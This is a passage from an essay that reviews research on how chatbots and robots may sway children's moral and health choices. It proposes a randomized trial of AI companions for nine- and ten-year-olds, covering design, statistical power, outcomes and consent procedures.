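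Some of the evidence concerns health and risk rather than morals. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) reports a pilot of an animated character that talked with families about the HPV vaccine. Intentions to vaccinate rose most when the adolescents took part themselves, but only eight adolescents were in that group. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes research in which avatars that encouraged risk made adolescents' choices riskier and avatars that discouraged it made their choices safer. As in the Hong Kong study, the influence could go in either direction, so whether an agent helps or harms depends on whoever writes its instructions.

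None of these studies measured children's moral judgments before and after weeks of talking with a language model and compared them with those of similar children who hadn't talked with one. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether AI companions are reshaping children's values.

### From adults to children

Some findings suggest that a chatbot would influence children more than adults. Children conformed to robots that adults ignored. The World Economic Forum's article cites the American Psychological Association's view that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy or intent. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, compared children of different ages in three studies with 415 participants and found that younger children were more inclined to credit robots with feelings. Children may also consult a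 machine on the subjects that shape their social judgment. In a Swedish experiment described in SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), six- and eight-year-olds took questions about other people's moods and motives to ChatGPT more often than to their own parent.

Other findings suggest that the effect on children may be smaller. Chatbots persuade adults on politics most effectively by packing in information, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), and a nine-year-old may not follow a dense argument or care about it. This matters less if advice without arguments works just as well. Teng and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios that people had rated near the middle of the scale, whereas young children firmly hold many of the rules that matter most to them, such as not hitting. Several children told Cayla off. Children also live with adults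 who contradict machines, while a student in a laboratory is alone.

Children's answers are probably less stable as well. Across all three groups in the doll study, children changed a quarter of their answers within one session. This could mean that their views are easier to change, or only that they answer the same question differently from minute to minute. Without a good comparison group, researchers would mistake inconsistent answers for easily changed views.

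The adult experiments therefore justify testing children, and some caution in the meantime, but they can't show how much a companion would change a child's mind. Reviews with "adolescents" in their titles can be misleading here. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers "adolescents and young adults", defined as people aged 15 to 39.

### A trial that could answer the question

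A useful trial would recruit about 660 children aged nine and ten, from religious and secular families in cities and the countryside. It would recruit families separately rather than whole classes, because classmates would discuss their companions with each other. The researchers would randomly assign each child to one of three versions of the same companion, all with the same memory, voice and time limits.

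| Group | What the companion does when a disputed question comes up |
|---|---|
| Opinion | Gives a short opinion and one honest reason |
| Both sides | Gives a reason on each side and no opinion |
| Referral | Suggests talking to the family |

The trial would use eight questions on which sensible people disagree, such as whether it is all right to tell your grandmother that you love a present you hate, whether a prize should go to the child who worked hardest or be shared by the whole team, and whether it is wrong to eat animals. For each child in the opinion group, a coin toss would decide which side the companion took on each question, whatever the child thought beforehand. The researchers would compare children who had heard opposite opinions. Any drift towards the middle would affect both groups equally, so this design avoids the main weakness of the Hong Kong study.

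If 175 children in each group finish the trial, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. An effect that size would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Recruiting 220 children per group allows for one in five to drop out. Because each child in the opinion group answers eight questions, the trial could detect a considerably smaller effect of the opinions themselves.

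The choice of comparison matters as much as the numbers. Comparing the companion with no companion would mix up the effect of its opinions with the effects of attention, novelty and screen time. With these three groups, the only planned difference is how the companion handles moral questions. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a recent plan to review how such trials choose their comparisons.

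A twelve-week trial with three or four short conversations a week would give a child enough time to get to know the companion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) shows that a shorter trial is practical, since its participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and changed their preferences about whom to turn to. Researchers should test the children before the trial, at the end, three months later and after a year.

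The main outcome should be the child's own answers to the eight questions, given in private to an adult who doesn't know which version the child had. The researchers should name this outcome publicly in advance, so that they can't pick the best of six comparisons afterwards. They should also measure:

- whether the child applies the companion's opinion to new cases it never mentioned
- how well the child can explain the other side, which might improve in the group that hears both
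- what the child does, for example by letting children give away stickers, a measure that *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021) used
- whether the child can say what the companion thinks, and so knows where the opinion came from
- answers about hitting and teasing, which shouldn't change, and which would be a reason to stop the trial if they got worse

### Permission and assent for the trial

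Since the trial offers healthy children no clear direct benefit, a local review board would have to judge its risk minimal to approve it. The researchers would have a fair case for minimal risk if they stuck to questions on which classmates already disagree, kept the opinions mild and limited the conversations to twelve weeks. They should leave out sex, self-harm and party politics.

Parents should see all eight questions and both opinions the companion might give, and be able to remove any question. A family of cattle farmers, for example, might remove the one about animals. One parent's permission would probably satisfy the board, but if two parents are raising the child, the researchers should ask both, because each has an interest in what the child comes to believe.

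In Kim and colleagues' study of teenagers, parents gave permission online and then passed a separate link to their teenagers, who completed an assent form before they began. That is reasonable for a 15-minute survey. For a twelve-week study with a companion, a researcher should talk with each child in person before the child meets the character, and check that the child understands what the companion is and how to stop.

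The child should also know what the trial is about. Vollmer and colleagues told the children that they were taking an "eye test", and explained afterwards that the robots had been trying to trick them. This did little harm because judging the length of lines didn't involve the children's values. In this trial, the researcher should say something like, "Sometimes it will tell you what it thinks. Other children's companions think the opposite. We want to see if children change their minds." This might weaken the effect, but it needn't ruin the trial. Teng and colleagues cite research in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even though they had been warned.

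Researchers should not repeat a question that a child refuses to answer, and they should let any child leave the trial without giving a reason. At the end, every child in the opinion group should hear the best case for the views their companion argued against, and the researchers should delete the companion's memory. Asking the children a year later whether they minded would not be enough, because a changed value can affect their answer.

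A trial this open can't test months of hidden steering, which is the influence that most needs testing. If no parent or child can authorize hidden steering, researchers can't subject 220 children to it to measure its effect. They could learn something from changes that companies make anyway. When a new model starts answering moral questions differently, researchers could compare children who were using the companion before and after the switch, with their families' permission to see the conversations. Companies would have to announce such changes in advance so that researchers could question the children beforehand.
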